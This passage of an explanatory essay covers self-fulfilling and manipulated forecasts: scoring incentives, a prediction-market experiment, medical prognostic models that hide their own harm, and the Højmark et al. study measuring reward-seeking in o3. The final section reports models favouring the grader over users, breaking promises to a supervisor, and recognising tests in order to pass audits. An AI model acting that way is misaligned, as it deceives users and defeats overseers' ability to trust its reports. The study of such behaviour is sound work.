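The auditor can also check whether the expert favours predictable options, although this isn't suspicious in itself, since the better option is sometimes also the more predictable one. The Brier score rewards steering towards the worse option only when the two chances of success add up to less than 100%, so the auditor can compare decisions where both options are likely to fail with decisions where both are likely to succeed. If the expert understates the better option's chances only in the first group, she may be pursuing her score. An expert with a different motive, such as a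 consultant who owns shares in a wind-turbine firm, would understate solar's chances in both groups.

The best evidence that an expert intends to manipulate the choice comes from changing her incentive while keeping the facts the same. If she believes A has a 50% chance, she has no honest reason to change that estimate when she learns B is no longer available.

### Traders with and without a reason to lie

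The urn experiment by Teschner and colleagues changed the incentive in this way. In some groups, the prices influenced the choice of urn. Two control groups had nothing to gain from misleading prices, because the decision-maker drew a ball from each urn in one group and chose an urn regardless of the prices in the other.

In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone with an automated market maker for eight rounds. The researchers made it easy for participants to discover how to manipulate. They excluded nearly half of the potential participants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected profit in each market. On average, manipulating paid about five times as much as honest trading.

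| How the decision-maker chose | Participants | Worse urn had the higher price | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Ignored the prices | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

In rounds where traders could gain by lying, the errors in the two prices added up to about 33 points in the group that saw both urns drawn, and to nearly 6 points more in the groups whose prices influenced the choice. The groups did not differ significantly in rounds where traders couldn't gain by lying. This suggests that some traders responded to the incentive. But the worse urn often had the higher price even when nobody had a reason to lie, so ordinary mistakes probably account for about four-fifths of the wrong choices under the max rule. Without the control groups, an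 auditor might have blamed manipulation for all of them.

In the second experiment, researchers paired 186 people and found no manipulation, but their estimate is imprecise. In rounds where traders could profit by lying, the max rule changed the combined price error by an estimated −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5. The increase of nearly 6 points among lone traders is only about 1.3 standard errors away from that estimate, so adding a second trader may have reduced manipulation without eliminating it.

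Teschner and colleagues acknowledge that they use "manipulation" for any departure from honest prices, whatever the reason. They report that they were tempted to trade honestly in their own practice runs, even though they knew how to manipulate such a market. People may learn to manipulate with experience and higher stakes. The American Civics Exchange, a market on political events, awarded prizes according to prices at a monthly deadline. In its first month, traders distorted the prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to a random closing time. Its traders had a similar opportunity to those in a decision market, although it wasn't one itself, because they could move a price when nobody had time to correct it.

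### Medical forecasts that doctors make come true

Doctors usually gain nothing when a patient dies as they predicted, but their forecasts can cause the same harm as manipulation. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect he will never recover a tolerable quality of life, so they and his family decide to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may be reasonable, but if the forecast was wrong, nobody will find out.

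Some patients like Hans would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these cases also prevent doctors from learning, even though the forecast changed only how the patient died. The records of a patient who would have died anyway look the same as those of one who would have recovered.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds an accurate model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom the treatment helps.

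To put numbers on this, suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common and the hospital used to treat everyone.

| | Survival with slow-growing tumours | Survival with fast-growing tumours | Average survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the model | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After using the model | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates patients who survive from those who die. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises because the patients with poor forecasts do even worse without treatment. In simulations that didn't assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1.

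A model's AUC can fall because its forecasts are helping patients. If doctors give extra treatment to patients with a high forecast risk of a heart attack, and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become harder to distinguish from everyone else's. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then abandon a policy that was saving lives.

Calibration changes in the radiotherapy example, since the model forecast 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But a change in calibration doesn't show whether the model harmed or helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes treatment only where treatment has no effect.

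Retraining can also hide the harm. If the hospital updates the model with the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours falls to 20% and is correct from then on. The hospital can't tell from the new records that radiotherapy would double these patients' chance of survival.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to use the model or work without it. If patients do worse with the caregivers who have the model, it is harmful, however accurate it looks. This is the same test as deciding some television cases without the forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also criticise American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI because the monitoring it describes focuses on predictive performance.

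### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

A random trial is much harder to justify when the advice is to withdraw life support. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge what would have happened if treatment had continued. Of 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation, 1,431 died in circumstances where decisions to limit treatment might have affected the outcome. Three or four experts from a pool of 38 reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive.

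In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. But at least one expert put it at 10% or more in only 14.2% of cases. These estimates are also opinions, not observed outcomes. The experts knew that the patients had died, and their experience comes from a field where doctors have often withdrawn treatment from patients they expected to do badly.

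Machine learning can reinforce such pessimism, as De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023) explain in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*. Hospital data often omit the treatment decisions that contributed to a death, so a model may learn doctors' mistaken beliefs as if they were facts about the disease. Doctors and models can then reinforce each other's errors. A model can also introduce a new mistake, or repeat a forecast that was right until treatment improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that recommends against a form of artificial lung support for stem-cell transplant patients because few of them survive. If the treatment improves, the hospital won't notice, because these patients no longer receive it.

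Forecasts can affect outcomes even when nobody wants them to come true. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had survived more often because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they might have sent these patients home, and more of them would have died. Those deaths would have alerted the hospital that the forecasts were wrong. But when a false forecast of high risk leads doctors to withhold care, the resulting deaths appear to confirm the forecast.

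When doctors can't randomise, they can still weaken the link between forecast and outcome. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial of care after cardiac arrest, requires an outside physician to make the forecast without recommending whether to withdraw life support. This assessment takes place at least 72 hours into the trial, and doctors may not withdraw support before it because of a presumed poor outcome. The delay gives some patients time to wake up, but doctors still can't test the forecasts for those who then lose support.

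*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. Developers could rely more on data from patients whose doctors had no AI forecast, or who received treatment despite a forecast that they would do poorly. This requires no experiment, but patients whose doctors kept treating them may have had better prospects for reasons the data don't include.

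### Whether training makes AI models aim at their score

An AI forecaster is scored, so an auditor also needs to know whether training has taught it to pursue a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what models believe about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers. A model is *reward-seeking* to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it thinks the grader rewards.

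The researchers trained two copies of a model on fictional documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes in the style its grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The two preferences need to conflict because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

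They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their preferences among those three changed much less.

A further test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. One copy of each version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy believed the reverse.

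| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would score well. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also checks the method on models with known aims. In one test, a model that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. The method did less well with a model trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader slightly in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think this model had learned its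 aim poorly.

These experiments are good evidence that training can make a model aim for a high score. However, they cover one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the fictional documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. None of the tasks involved forecasting, let alone forecasting an event the model could affect, so the results don't show that AI forecasters manipulate decisions. They do support the previous section's warning that a good training record doesn't show what a model is aiming for.

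To adapt the method to forecasting, developers could train one copy of the model to believe that the broadcaster always follows its forecasts and another to believe that she ignores them, then compare the two copies' forecasts for A. An honest model should give the same number in both cases.

Telling the model these things in a question would be less reliable. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, some models recognised the test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. A reward-seeking forecaster could pass an audit in the same way if it knew when the audit was happening. Random trials are harder to evade because the broadcaster can randomly choose which decisions to test after the model has given its forecasts.
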